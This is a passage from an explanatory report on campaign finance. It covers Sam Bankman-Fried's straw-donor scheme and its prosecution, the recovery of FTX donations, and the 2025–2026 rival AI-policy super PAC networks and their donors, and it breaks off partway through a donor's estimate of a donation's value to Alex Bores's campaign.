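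Blockworks' *New indictment alleges Sam Bankman-Fried gave more than $100M to politicians* reported that FEC data showed more than $40 million in 2022 donations under Bankman-Fried's own name. More than half of that went to Protect Our Future, which focused on pandemic prevention. He also gave openly to House Majority PAC, which supports Democrats, and to GMI PAC, the crypto industry's committee.

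Bankman-Fried could have legally hidden the rest of his donations by giving through a 501(c)(4) group, and Fortune (2024) notes that he later claimed to have used dark money networks. But such groups can't give to candidates, and he could give each candidate only $5,800 in his own name. Using two straw donors as well raised the total to $17,400 per candidate.

Prosecutors found dozens of cases in which he got around the limit this way. The extra $11,600 per candidate was trivial compared with the millions he could give super PACs, yet he took a serious legal risk to give it. He probably did so because candidates notice people who give to them directly, and super PACs can't donate to candidates.

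### The charge that never reached a jury

The first indictment of Bankman-Fried, in December 2022, included a count of conspiring to break campaign finance law and defraud the FEC. A much more detailed indictment, with twelve counts, followed on 23 February 2023. According to Law & Crime, it alleged that he had used straw donors to secretly extend his "bipartisan influence".

Police had arrested Bankman-Fried in the Bahamas, where he lived, and he agreed to extradition on the campaign finance charge along with the others. But after he arrived in the United States, the Bahamian government told Washington that it had not extradited him on that charge. Extradition treaties normally allow a country to try someone only for the offences for which he was extradited, a principle known as specialty. The prosecutors dropped the count and later wrote that they could not take it to trial "for that reason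 alone".

Prosecutors kept the donations in the case anyway. A new indictment in August 2023 alleged, as part of the fraud, that Sam Bankman-Fried had spent more than $100 million of stolen customer funds on politics. Judge Lewis Kaplan ruled that the jury could hear about the straw donors because the evidence was directly relevant to the other charges, including Bankman-Fried's motive and his relations with the other conspirators.

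On 2 November 2023 the jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud, conspiracy and money laundering. No jury has convicted him of a campaign finance offence, although newspaper summaries often leave this unclear.

The donations came up again at his sentencing, where a judge may consider conduct that no jury has ruled on if it more likely than not happened. The defence argued that the prosecutors had not met even that standard. It also complained that Kaplan had not let it call Bradley Smith, a law professor and former FEC chairman, to testify about how large donors normally operate. The prosecutors pointed to Singh's testimony, the chat, the spreadsheet and bank records tracing money from Alameda through all three men's accounts to campaigns. They wrote that Smith's general evidence could not explain away payments through other people's accounts. They were surely right about this,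 since large donors do not normally book a donation as a loan to somebody else.

Prosecutors asked for 40 to 50 years. In March 2024 Kaplan sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. The donations probably made little difference to the length of the sentence, because prosecutors calculated that his fraud on customers, investors or lenders alone would have put him at the top of the federal sentencing guidelines.

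A federal appeals court upheld Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction in June 2026. The judges wrote that he had used FTX as "his own personal piggy bank" and listed political contributions among his purchases, according to the Associated Press' *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud conviction* (2026). In September he asked the Supreme Court to take the case. His main complaint, according to The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (2026), is that the trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, let the government suggest huge losses but stopped the defence from showing that FTX had enough assets to repay everyone. He says customers have now been repaid with interest.

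The appeals court had rejected a version of this argument, relying on *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), in which the Supreme Court held that a person can commit wire fraud without intending to leave the victim worse off overall. If that reasoning stands, a donor who takes customers' money for politics has defrauded them even if he expects to return it. The petition also challenges the forfeiture as an excessive fine. The justices were due to decide before the end of 2026 whether to hear the case.

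Bankman-Fried has been seeking a pardon from Donald Trump (McGreevy, *Convicted crypto fraudster seeking Trump pardon loses bid*, 2026). In July the Senate unanimously passed a resolution condemning the request (Keely, *Senate Unanimously Opposes SBF's Quest For Clemency*, 2026). FTX's executives had earlier given directly to one in three members of Congress, according to a CoinDesk count cited by Fortune (2023).

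### Singh, Salame and Michelle Bond

Singh pleaded guilty in February 2023 to conspiring to break campaign finance law and to his part in defrauding customers. He became an important witness against Bankman-Fried. In October 2024 Kaplan sentenced him to time served and three years of supervised release, so he did not go to prison.

Salame received a much harsher sentence. He pleaded guilty in September 2023 to the donation conspiracy and to conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, a charge that concerned the bank accounts that received customers' dollars. The prosecutors accepted that he had not known about the theft of customers' money at the time, and asked for five to seven years in prison. Kaplan sentenced him to seven and a half years and ordered him to forfeit more than $6 million and pay more than $5 million in restitution, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office,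 Southern District of New York's *Former FTX Executive Ryan Salame Sentenced To 90 Months In Prison*. He was still in prison in September 2026.

Salame received a longer sentence than Singh, mostly because Singh cooperated, although Singh had helped defraud FTX's customers and Salame had not. Prosecutors also wanted Salame's sentence to deter others, and told the court that would-be violators must understand that campaign finance crimes "are not minor offenses".

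The remaining case is against Michelle Bond, a lawyer and crypto lobbyist who is now Salame's wife. She lost the 2022 Republican primary for a House seat in New York. Prosecutors charged her in August 2024. They allege that she illegally financed her campaign with $400,000 that FTX paid her under a consulting agreement Salame arranged, and with hundreds of thousands of dollars more that he sent her between June and August 2022. They also accuse her of hiding the source of the money and making false statements to a congressional committee and the FEC. According to Cointelegraph, each of the four counts carries up to five years in prison. Bond has pleaded not guilty.

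Salame had already accepted responsibility for an excessive contribution of this kind as part of his plea. According to the prosecutors' memorandum, he gave the legal maximum to a "close associate" in June 2022, then wired hundreds of thousands of dollars to the associate's personal account, and the associate immediately passed the money to the campaign. More than $200,000 of it arrived after the primary, to pay off debts. The prosecutors did not name the candidate, but the dates and method match the charges against Bond.

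Bond tried to have her case dismissed, arguing that the government had promised not to pursue her if Salame pleaded guilty. At a meeting in 2023, the prosecutor Danielle Sassoon had said that a plea would conclude the parts of the investigation that concerned Salame, but added that she was making no promises outside the written agreement. Judge George Daniels found that the government had made no such promise. Bond's former lawyer had testified that she had not understood Sassoon's remark as a promise at the time. *FTX Exec's Wife Headed For Spring Campaign Finance Trial* (Bishop, 2026) reports that on 16 September 2026 a judge rescheduled the trial for spring 2027.

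If the allegations are true, a crypto executive paid for his partner Bond's run for Congress with his employer's help, and her campaign had nothing to do with pandemics or any other catastrophic risk.

### Getting the money back

When FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, new managers took over the companies and began collecting what they could for creditors. In early February 2023 they wrote to politicians, political committees and other recipients of FTX money, asking them to return it by the end of the month. The managers reserved the right to sue those who refused and to claim interest.

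The legal basis for recovering the donations was fraudulent transfer law. A bankrupt company's estate can recover payments the company made in the two years before bankruptcy if it made them to cheat its creditors. The estate can also recover payments the company made while insolvent without getting "reasonably equivalent value" in return, whatever the intention. State laws often allow recovery of payments made more than two years before bankruptcy.

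Political committees have a weak defence against such a claim because they give donors nothing that a bankruptcy court could count as value, and selling an official favour would be bribery. A supplier who sold Alameda computers at a fair price, by contrast, can keep the money because Alameda received computers for it. Acting in good faith does not protect a campaign unless it also gave value. Sending the money through Singh's or Salame's account makes little difference, since the estate can pursue later recipients as well as the first one.

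Many politicians responded to the scandal by giving the sum they had received to charity. This avoided the embarrassment of keeping the money but did nothing for FTX's creditors. The estate warned that such donations would not settle its claim, which was against whoever had received the money, for the value received. A member of Congress who had accepted $2,900 and donated it to a food bank could still owe the estate $2,900. In principle, the estate could also try to recover the money from the charity.

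Other recipients said they would return the money, including the Democratic Party's national committee and its House and Senate campaign committees, which in December 2022 promised to return more than $1 million between them. Alongside the estate, the government was trying to recover donations for the victims. By March 2024, 251 candidates had returned more than $3 million, according to a prosecutors' filing reported by CoinDesk (2024).

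That is roughly $12,000 per candidate and about 3 per cent of the $100 million. The figure may leave out money that went straight to the estate, and it excludes anything recovered since. The share is so small in large part because the biggest gifts had gone to super PACs, which spent them on advertising before FTX collapsed. Television stations could keep their fees because they had supplied airtime in exchange, and a super PAC that has finished its work has little left to seize. Candidates who had received a few thousand dollars could easily return it, but these refunds added little to the total.

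For customers the sum hardly mattered. They had lost about $8 billion, and what they eventually recovered came mostly from FTX's other assets.

### Pandemics, crypto and access

In their memorandum on Salame, prosecutors said the donations were meant to improve his and Bankman-Fried's personal standing, raise FTX's profile and win over candidates who could help pass laws favourable to the company. They also listed legislation on "other causes favored by Bankman-Fried and his co-conspirators" as a motive. Pandemic prevention would fit that last category, though the prosecutors did not say so.

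Salame wrote privately to his confidant that the plan was "to weed out anti crypto dems for pro crypto dems" and to do the same among Republicans. This is better evidence than anything the lawyers said later, because he had no reason in private to make anyone's motives look better or worse. The plan covered both parties, so he can't have been describing only his own Republican giving. Salame's lawyers also acknowledged that his donations had got him meetings with leaders of the House and Senate.

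The court papers contain no such message about pandemics, and the heavy spending on Flynn remains the best evidence of a real interest in them. Bankman-Fried also funded Guarding Against Pandemics. Prosecutors wrote in their memorandum, in a passage reprinted by HackerNoon, that he did so with customers' money routed through Alameda. They argued that he deserved no credit for giving away other people's money, but did not claim that the group's interest in pandemics was false.

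According to the memorandum on Salame, Bankman-Fried and others at FTX "purported to follow" effective altruism, whereas Salame "sought money and influence". Salame is therefore a poor guide to what the movement's donors wanted, even though much of the disguised money was donated in his name.

The motives are especially hard to separate in the race for Vermont's only House seat. Becca Balint was running against Molly Gray, in whom Guarding Against Pandemics had lost interest. After Balint met Gabe Bankman-Fried, her campaign added a detailed section on pandemic preparedness to its website. Seven Days, a Vermont newspaper, found that the wording was nearly identical to that used by two Chicago-area candidates whom Protect Our Future was funding. Singh's $1.1 million then went to the LGBTQ Victory Fund's committee, which backed Balint. Employees and associates of Bankman-Fried, including Singh,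 also gave her at least $26,100 directly.

The Vermont money seems to have been meant to support work on pandemics, since Gabe Bankman-Fried's group chose its candidates on that subject. But it was presented as a gay rights donation from a man whom the consultant had described as the centre-left face of the operation. Voters who looked up the source would have found no mention of Sam Bankman-Fried or pandemics. In this case concealment served the pandemic agenda as well as the crypto one, so whether a gift was open or hidden does not show whether it was altruistic or selfish.

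Bankman-Fried may not have seen a conflict between helping FTX and preventing pandemics. He had gone into finance to earn money and give it away, an approach popular among effective altruists. On that view, a law that made FTX richer would also make more money available for preventing pandemics, and a senator willing to meet him about one subject might listen to him on the other. But this reasoning can justify almost any spending on the company's or the donor's own influence. The donations alone also cannot establish his "real" motive, because the same gift could serve all of his aims.

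### What recipients could have known

A campaign that received a cheque from Singh in 2022 could see his name, address and employer. If it had checked federal records, it would also have found gifts from Bankman-Fried and Salame, and might have guessed that colleagues at one company were coordinating. Donors can legally coordinate as long as each gives their own money. The evidence that they were not giving their own money was in Alameda's bank records and in private chats, which campaign treasurers could not see.

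The theft was even better hidden. When Alameda's lenders asked for its balance sheet in 2022, the firm sent them a false one. A House candidate with a handful of staff could not reasonably be expected to discover what professional lenders missed with billions of dollars at stake. Accepting a straw donation is an offence only if the recipient knows about it, although a treasurer who later discovers that a contribution was illegal must refund it within 30 days. Prosecutors have accused neither Balint nor the Victory Fund of wrongdoing, but they say Bond knew exactly where her money came from.

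Some people in politics did know more. The consultant who spoke of the "face of our spending" clearly understood that Singh's gifts belonged to a joint operation, but may not have known whose money it was. Candidates who dealt with Guarding Against Pandemics also knew that the brothers wanted something done about pandemics, a goal that was public and legal.

All of them could have asked why a 30-year-old with a new fortune from a lightly regulated industry was giving away so much money so quickly. Opponents in Oregon and elsewhere did ask, mostly to suggest that he was buying favorable crypto laws. They were right to be suspicious, but none of them suspected that the money belonged to his customers.

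## The rival AI networks of 2025–2026 and who pays for them

For two years after FTX collapsed, nobody replaced Bankman-Fried as a large election donor for this cause. In 2023 and 2024, AI safety donors paid mainly for research, fellowships and lobbying. Open Philanthropy, for example, helped fund the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. In California, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, co-sponsored a 2024 bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic misuse. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Such work could give sympathetic legislators expert advice but could not help them in a hard election.

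The AI industry began spending heavily on politics in late 2024, first courting the incoming Trump administration and then turning to the midterms, according to *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a report from Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter campaign finance rules. By then the industry had a reason to care who sat in Congress. NOTUS (2026) reported that opponents in both parties had twice blocked attempts in 2025 to limit state AI laws through pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

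### Leading the Future

Leading the Future registered as a super PAC on 15 August 2025. Its strategists, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, modeled it on Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, which supported friendly candidates in both parties and attacked unfriendly ones.

About 99 per cent of the super PAC's money comes from two sources. One is Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna, who gave $12.5 million each in 2025. The other is Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which has invested in OpenAI. The two men gave $12.5 million each in 2025, and they and the firm added $25 million in the first three months of 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. The two sources together gave $75 million of the $75.98 million the super PAC had taken in by 14 October 2026, according to the FEC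 figures in Libnanews' *Demokratisches Primat von 2028* (2026). Perplexity, an AI search company, gave $100,000.

In a May complaint to the FEC, the Campaign Legal Center (2026) gave a higher figure for the donors' spending on the network, over $125 million. The complaint lists $50 million from a16z and another $50 million from Andreessen and Horowitz personally. The committee's total receipts are too small to include both, so the complaint probably counts the same money twice, under the firm's name and under its owners' names.

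Leading the Future funds two other super PACs instead of buying election advertisements itself. American Mission supports Republicans, and Think Big supports Democrats. The mission statements on their websites are nearly identical except for the party. Each received $5 million in 2025, $5 million in the first quarter of 2026 and $10 million in the second. Donors who want to help only one party can also give directly to one of the two. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, gave $250,000 to American Mission through a company of his, and the investor Ron Conway gave $500,000 to Think Big. Leading the Future also gave $3 million to a Florida committee that supports the Republican Byron Donalds for governor.

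The public can see who funds the advertisements but not who makes them. By the end of April, American Mission had paid 94.4 per cent of its spending to Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big had paid 96.8 per cent of its spending to Lantern Production Consultants. Both companies were registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025 and use mail centres in Nevada as their addresses. The Campaign Legal Center could find no website for either. American Mission reported paying Summit Ridge for television and digital advertisements, text messages, consulting, website services and banking fees.

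The Campaign Legal Center argues that these companies only pass the money on, and that the law requires the super PACs to name the firms that do the work. Disclosure matters partly because outsiders compare filings to find consultants who work for both a candidate and a super PAC, which can be evidence of illegal coordination. The two companies had received $38.7 million between them by late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept. Leading the Future has defended its tactics as legal. The FEC cannot rule on the complaint because it still lacks a quorum.

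In 2025, Leading the Future gave $5 million to the network's 501(c)(4) group, Build American AI, which tries to improve the industry's public image rather than support particular candidates. The Campaign Legal Center cites a Wired report that the group has paid lifestyle influencers to promote American AI.

### Why the announced totals are larger than the filings

Leading the Future's first full filing, on 30 January 2026, showed that it had raised $50.3 million, while the network said it had raised $125 million. In April the network increased its claim to "more than $140 million", when the super PAC's filings added up to about $75 million.

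Part of the difference is pledged money. Fox News' *AI power players pour cash into competitive primaries* (2026) described the $125 million as "commitments", and the FEC counts only money that a committee has received. The announced totals also include non-profits, which do not report their income to the FEC. The network said it had over $70 million in hand at the start of 2026, but Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found $49.6 million in the filings of the super PAC and its affiliates. If the network's figure was right, about $20 million was held by Build American AI or another group that does not report its income to the FEC.

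The super PAC had received about $75.3 million by the end of March. It received well under $1 million in the next six and a half months, so very little of the remaining money donors had promised arrived. In September Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million, according to a New York Times report relayed by the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. It isn't clear whether the network had already counted that gift in its $140 million.

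Outsiders can also accidentally inflate the totals by counting the same money more than once. Suppose Andreessen gives $1 million to Leading the Future, which passes it to Think Big, which spends it on advertisements. The same million appears in both committees' receipts and in a report of election spending. Leading the Future had paid out $52.16 million by mid-October, but $47 million of that went to other committees. Adding the $52.16 million to what those committees spent would count most of it twice.

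The filings are a better guide than the announced totals to what the network could spend on elections. But the announced totals could still influence legislators, because a legislator considering in April whether to sponsor an AI bill could not have known that most of the promised money would not arrive.

### Meta and the president's allies

Meta runs separate committees and concentrates on state politics. It has announced $20 million for a super PAC in California and $45 million for another, the American Technology Excellence Project, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Meta and Google also support a third committee that works on California's legislative races. With Congress stalled on AI, states such as California can regulate these companies sooner. Meta budgeted its $65 million for state contests, so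 the sum does not belong in comparisons of the two networks' spending on congressional races.

Innovation Council Action is another 501(c)(4) on the industry's side, but it is loyal mainly to President Trump. Taylor Budowich, a former Trump deputy chief of staff, leads it, and the White House adviser David Sacks supports it. It has said it will spend $100 million and plans to score members of Congress on their support for Trump's AI agenda.

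### Public First

Former Representatives Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, launched Public First in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future. Like Leading the Future, it has a separate super PAC for each party, Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats and Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans. A third, Public First PAC, can support either party but has mostly passed its money to the other two.

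The main difference between the networks is the kind of group that receives most of the money. Leading the Future's large donors give to a super PAC, while Public First collects most of its money through Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group that can keep its donors' names private.

Public First originally aimed to raise $50 million. On 30 June 2026 it said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Those ten days included the New York primary in which Leading the Future's arm spent heavily against Alex Bores, and Public First's organisers attributed the surge in donations to a backlash against such spending. A further $20 million from the AI company Anthropic in July would take the total past $100 million, more than Leading the Future's super PAC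 has ever received, but nobody outside Public First can check its figures.

Yet in July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* still described the safety groups as far behind the industry. Both accounts can be right, because Axios looked at what super PACs had reported. At the end of June, Leading the Future held $31.5 million, while Public First's three super PACs held about $2.1 million combined. The gap in spending was smaller. By mid-July, Leading the Future's committees had spent $23.5 million on congressional races and Public First's had spent $16.6 million, according to figures from the research group OpenSecrets in WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026).

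Most of the money Public First's super PACs spent came from donors the public cannot identify. By Transformer's count, Public First Action sent them at least $5.5 million by the end of March. It sent Jobs and Democracy PAC nearly $10 million more in the next three months, and it also gave $2 million to the Latino Victory Fund for the Colorado race.

People who gave directly to the super PACs are identified by name, and they are mostly AI researchers and employees of AI companies. Public First PAC raised about $3.4 million between April and June, much of it from Anthropic's staff. The largest sum was a personal gift of $1 million from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in July in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*. Public First PAC passed almost all of that quarter's money to Jobs and Democracy PAC.

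Carson has always admitted that Leading the Future has more to spend on elections. He says Public First needs less money because most voters already want stronger rules for AI. He told NOTUS that his opponents "can't just hope to co-opt a complacent public."

### What Anthropic's $40 million can pay for

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude and competes with OpenAI, is the only publicly known donor to Public First Action. When Anthropic (2026) announced its first $20 million on 12 February, it complained that "vast resources" had gone to political organisations opposing AI safeguards and said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines". It described Public First Action's work as public education and policy, and did not say whether the money could go to campaigns.

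Many journalists assumed that Anthropic's $20 million donation to Public First could be used to influence federal elections. Birnbaum, in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*, said the gift would strengthen the fight against Leading the Future. Two months later, Transformer asked Anthropic whether the donation complied with the ban on political contributions by federal contractors. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections". Neither Anthropic nor Public First had mentioned this restriction before, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*.

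Transformer argued that the misunderstanding had helped Public First by making it look like a match for Leading the Future, though it lacked the money to be one, and called the group a "paper tiger". That judgement now looks too harsh, since the group's super PACs went on to spend several times as much as they had by April. The complaint about candour is harder to dismiss, because both organisations ask AI companies to be open with the public but left a widely reported error about their own money uncorrected for two months.

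On 21 July Anthropic (2026) announced the second $20 million donation and stated that neither donation could be used "to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state, or local office". Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) reported the gift the next day. The restriction therefore covers all $40 million and is broader than the one the spokesperson described in April, which mentioned only federal elections.

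Public First Action cannot pass Anthropic's money to its super PACs or use it to tell people how to vote. It can spend the money on opinion polls, educational events and lobbying for legislation. *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported in July that the group also has a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among conservatives. Such work would fit the restrictions on Anthropic's money, but Public First has not said whose money pays for it.

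Issue advertisements are less clear-cut. They discuss a political subject and may name a candidate, but they don't ask anyone to vote for one. Public First Action told viewers that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked them to call him and urge him to stand firm on AI safeguards. A non-profit that avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat" does not have to report such an advertisement to the FEC in the way a super PAC would. Anthropic's condition sounds stricter, because praise for a sitting congressman in an election year could easily influence an election. Whether it would rule out the Gottheimer advertisement depends on how Anthropic and Public First read the word "influence". There is no evidence that Anthropic's money paid for the advertisement.

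Anthropic's gifts may also make it easier for Public First Action to spend other people's money on elections. Lawyers usually interpret the limit on a 501(c)(4) group's election work as less than half of its spending. By its own account, Public First Action had raised roughly $60 million from other donors by the end of June. If it spent only that money, less than $30 million could go to elections. If it also spent Anthropic's $40 million on education and policy, its total spending would be $100 million, and it could spend just under $50 million on elections, all of it from other donors.

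So far this effect is mostly theoretical. Public First Action is known to have sent about $17 million to super PACs by the end of June, which is well below either ceiling, and Transformer thought the group might have to stay far below half to be safe. But the condition doesn't separate Anthropic's money from the election campaign as completely as the announcement implies, because a group with $40 million for polling and public education can save other donors' money for its super PACs.

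The condition does not apply to Anthropic's staff. Amodei's $1 million donation to a super PAC was his own money. In April the company also set up AnthroPAC, a committee that can give directly to candidates of both parties. Employees fund it voluntarily with up to $5,000 a year each, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Large companies often have such committees.

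OpenAI similarly says it is not taking part in the midterms, and the Brockmans give in a personal capacity. They have given 25 times as much as Amodei. Anthropic's official position is also that it stays out of elections, but it has put $40 million of company money into the organisation that runs its side's super PACs, which makes it hard to describe the company as uninvolved.

### Guardrails Alliance

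Guardrails Alliance, a newer pro-regulation super PAC, has no formal connection to Public First. Democratic organisers founded it with support from tech workers. It wants strong AI safety rules, but also campaigns for workers' rights and against what it sees as attempts by AI billionaires to buy elections. That makes it more openly partisan than Public First, which needs Republicans to trust it.

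It reported nearly $400,000 in hand at the end of June. By the election it had spent more than $1 million each against Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California, and Aaron Flint, a Republican candidate in Montana, so it must have raised most of its money after June. Donors who gave after mid-October will not appear in its reports until after the vote.

### What voters can find out

The two networks hide different things.

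| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Where most of the money enters | A super PAC | A 501(c)(4), Public First Action |
| Known large donors | Greg and Anna Brockman; Andreessen, Horowitz and a16z | Anthropic (not for elections); Dario Amodei |
| What it says it has raised | More than $140 million (April) | More than $80 million (June) |
| What outsiders can check | $75.98 million received by the main super PAC (mid-October) | Only what its super PACs report |
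| Committees that buy the advertisements | American Mission, Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC, Defending Our Values PAC |
| Donors it does not have to name | Those who give to Build American AI | Those who give to Public First Action, including money it passes to super PACs |
| Who does the work | Mostly hidden behind two Delaware companies | – |

Voters can learn more about who pays for Leading the Future's advertisements than about who pays for Jobs and Democracy's. Think Big's filings show that its money came from Leading the Future, and a voter could trace that money to Brockman and Andreessen. A search for the funders of a Jobs and Democracy advertisement would usually identify only Public First Action.

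Leading the Future is not very transparent either. The FEC complaint concerns a legal duty that American Mission and Think Big may have broken, whereas Public First's use of a non-profit is legal and common. According to Transformer, Perplexity's $100,000 also came through a technically separate company, Perplex AI, because Perplexity is a federal contractor and is barred from contributing itself.

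### What each side says it wants

Leading the Future says it will support candidates in either party who want one national set of rules for AI. Its leaders argue that different laws in every state would slow American companies and help China catch up, and that AI will bring jobs and economic growth. They say national rules should also protect children, users and communities. In its mission statement, the network promises to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" and the people who support them.

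Public First wants AI companies to reveal more about how they manage risks. It also favours export controls on AI chips and rules aimed at the most dangerous uses of AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). In its February announcement, Anthropic names biological weapons and cyberattacks as the first of these uses. The network opposes pre-emption of state laws unless Congress passes a strong federal standard.

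Each network doubts the other's sincerity. Public First's spokesman says Leading the Future wants no real regulation and talks about a federal standard to hide that. In a news report, NOTUS called "national regulatory framework" a euphemism for blocking state laws. Leading the Future's spokesman has warned against handing America's technological future to "extreme ideological gatekeepers". The independent researcher Molly White told NPR that the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Anthropic replies that the rules it supports would increase scrutiny of companies like itself and spare smaller developers.

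Leading the Future's main donors have a plain commercial motive, since they own stakes in companies that state laws would regulate. That does not make the group's argument wrong, because a company operating in 50 states has a real reason to want one set of rules. Public First's donors are more mixed. Anthropic could gain if rules slowed its rivals, but a researcher who gives his own money out of fear of a catastrophe has much less to gain financially. Nobody can judge the motives of anonymous donors.

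Both networks say they would accept a national law, but they disagree about how strict it should be and what should happen to state laws before Congress passes one. The dispute over state laws may matter more for now, because by the summer of 2026 Congress was doing little to write a national law. If Congress blocked state laws without replacing them, AI companies would face very few rules, whereas if it did nothing, states would keep writing their own.

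## What a donation buys: individual giving and the attempt to calculate its value

A few very rich people and companies supply most of the known money in the two AI networks. But hard money, which goes directly to candidates, has to come from many people, because each person, however rich, may give a House candidate at most $7,000 over the primary and general election. In the 2026 cycle, AI safety donors began giving these sums to the same few candidates at the same time. One donor tried to calculate what a donation would achieve, in enough detail for others to check his work.

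### How donors came to give together

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, announced his campaign for Congress on 20 October 2025. He had written the RAISE Act, a bill requiring developers of the largest AI models to follow a safety plan and report dangerous incidents. The same day, Eric Neyman (2025) published *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. Neyman wrote that he planned to give Bores the full $7,000 and that many readers should too.

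The blogger Scott Alexander made the same appeal in *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds*. His model was AIPAC, which has enough committed, well-off supporters to raise a lot of hard money. He estimated that a thousand effective altruists giving $7,000 each could raise $7 million, and he published an email address for people willing to help organise them. He blamed the slow start partly on the collapse of FTX, which had destroyed the movement's early political organisation and made people wary of building another.

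Neyman asked donors to use a special link on ActBlue, an online donation platform, instead of the campaign's website. Bores could tell from the link that the donor cared about AI safety. Without it, his staff would have seen only a name, an address and an employer, and would not have known whether the donor cared about AI, housing or trade unions.

Neyman also asked people to give that day. Campaigns often announce how much they raised in their first 24 hours, and a large sum helps persuade unions and other politicians that a candidate is worth endorsing. Erik Bottcher, a city council member running for the same seat, had raised $683,000 on his first day, a state record. Neyman thought beating this figure would change how people saw Bores.

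This meant asking people for $7,000 on the day they first heard of the candidate. Neyman apologised for what he called "a big, unfair ask". He advised readers who could not assess the case in a day to wait, although he thought waiting would make their gifts about 20 per cent less effective, and he invited arguments against donating. The effective altruists who gave to Carrick Flynn in 2022 had seen very few public estimates, whereas Neyman's readers could dispute all of his numbers, and several did.

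Two days later, Scott Wiener entered the race for Nancy Pelosi's seat in San Francisco. Wiener, a California state senator, had sponsored the AI bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Neyman wrote a second appeal, rating a launch-day gift to Wiener about 75 per cent as valuable as one to Bores. One donor to Bores had also given to Flynn. He had learned from Flynn's defeat to check early whether voters liked a candidate, and he was reassured that Bores had already won a seat in the state legislature.

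### How much individuals gave

The largest published total, $48 million, covers much more than hard money. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent that amount on Democratic and Republican races. The total includes gifts from researchers such as Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI and Aryan Bhatt of Redwood, an AI safety research group. It also includes Guardrails Alliance, which had raised $11.7 million between its super PAC and its 501(c)(4). Curi did not name the analyst who produced the figure.

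Most of the $48 million must be super PAC money, because it would take almost 6,900 gifts of $7,000 to reach that sum. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) puts super PAC spending by AI safety groups and their populist allies at $44.4 million by 6 November. The two counts cover different dates and possibly different groups, so the difference between them doesn't measure hard money.

Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* reports 302 donations from Anthropic employees, worth more than $880,000, and 162 from OpenAI employees, worth more than $300,000, in campaign filings up to the end of March 2026. The Anthropic donors averaged over $12,500 each, which implies about 70 people. Half of them gave $6,500 or less. The three largest donors gave $146,000, $87,000 and $52,000, nearly a third of the Anthropic total. Since a donor can give each candidate at most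 $7,000, the largest donor must have supported at least 21 campaigns.

Bores received $186,000 from Anthropic's staff and Wiener more than $110,000. Both also received money from employees of AI safety organisations and of Coefficient Giving, Transformer's main donor. The count leaves out people who gave too little for campaigns to report their names, and relies on donors to state their employer correctly.

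The donors do not all belong to one organised group. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active among New York's effective altruists, told Curi that he started giving after seeing Leading the Future's early fundraising. He did not want AI companies to gain the influence that crypto companies had gained in 2024. He has given to candidates of both parties who seemed open to taking the risks of AI seriously.

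Brendan Steinhauser, a strategist who has worked for both campaigns and super PACs, told Transformer that candidates prefer hard money partly because an outside group's clumsy ad can damage them. In a comment on Transformer, a reader replied that super PACs had spent $25 million on AI-related races, and that the Anthropic employees' $880,000 would have to be roughly 20 times as efficient to matter as much.

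The reader had a point, although the comparison is a little unfair because the $25 million covers super PACs on both sides and the $880,000 covers the staff of one company. Even Neyman, who is enthusiastic about hard money, guessed that an early dollar given to a campaign is worth about four super PAC dollars, not 20.

### Neyman's estimate, step by step

Neyman first considered when a donation to Bores could change the result. Bores was running in a safe Democratic district, so only the primary mattered. A few hundred extra votes would change nothing if he won it comfortably or lost it badly, but an extra 1,000 would make him the winner if he would otherwise lose by fewer than that.

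He first estimated the chance of such a narrow defeat with a simple model. He assumed that the winner's margin could be anything from 0 to 30 percentage points, with every value equally likely, so the chance of a margin below one point was 1 in 30. He gave Bores a two-in-three chance of being one of the top two candidates in such a close race, and then an even chance of being the one who lost. Multiplying these probabilities gives 1 in 90, or 1.1 per cent.

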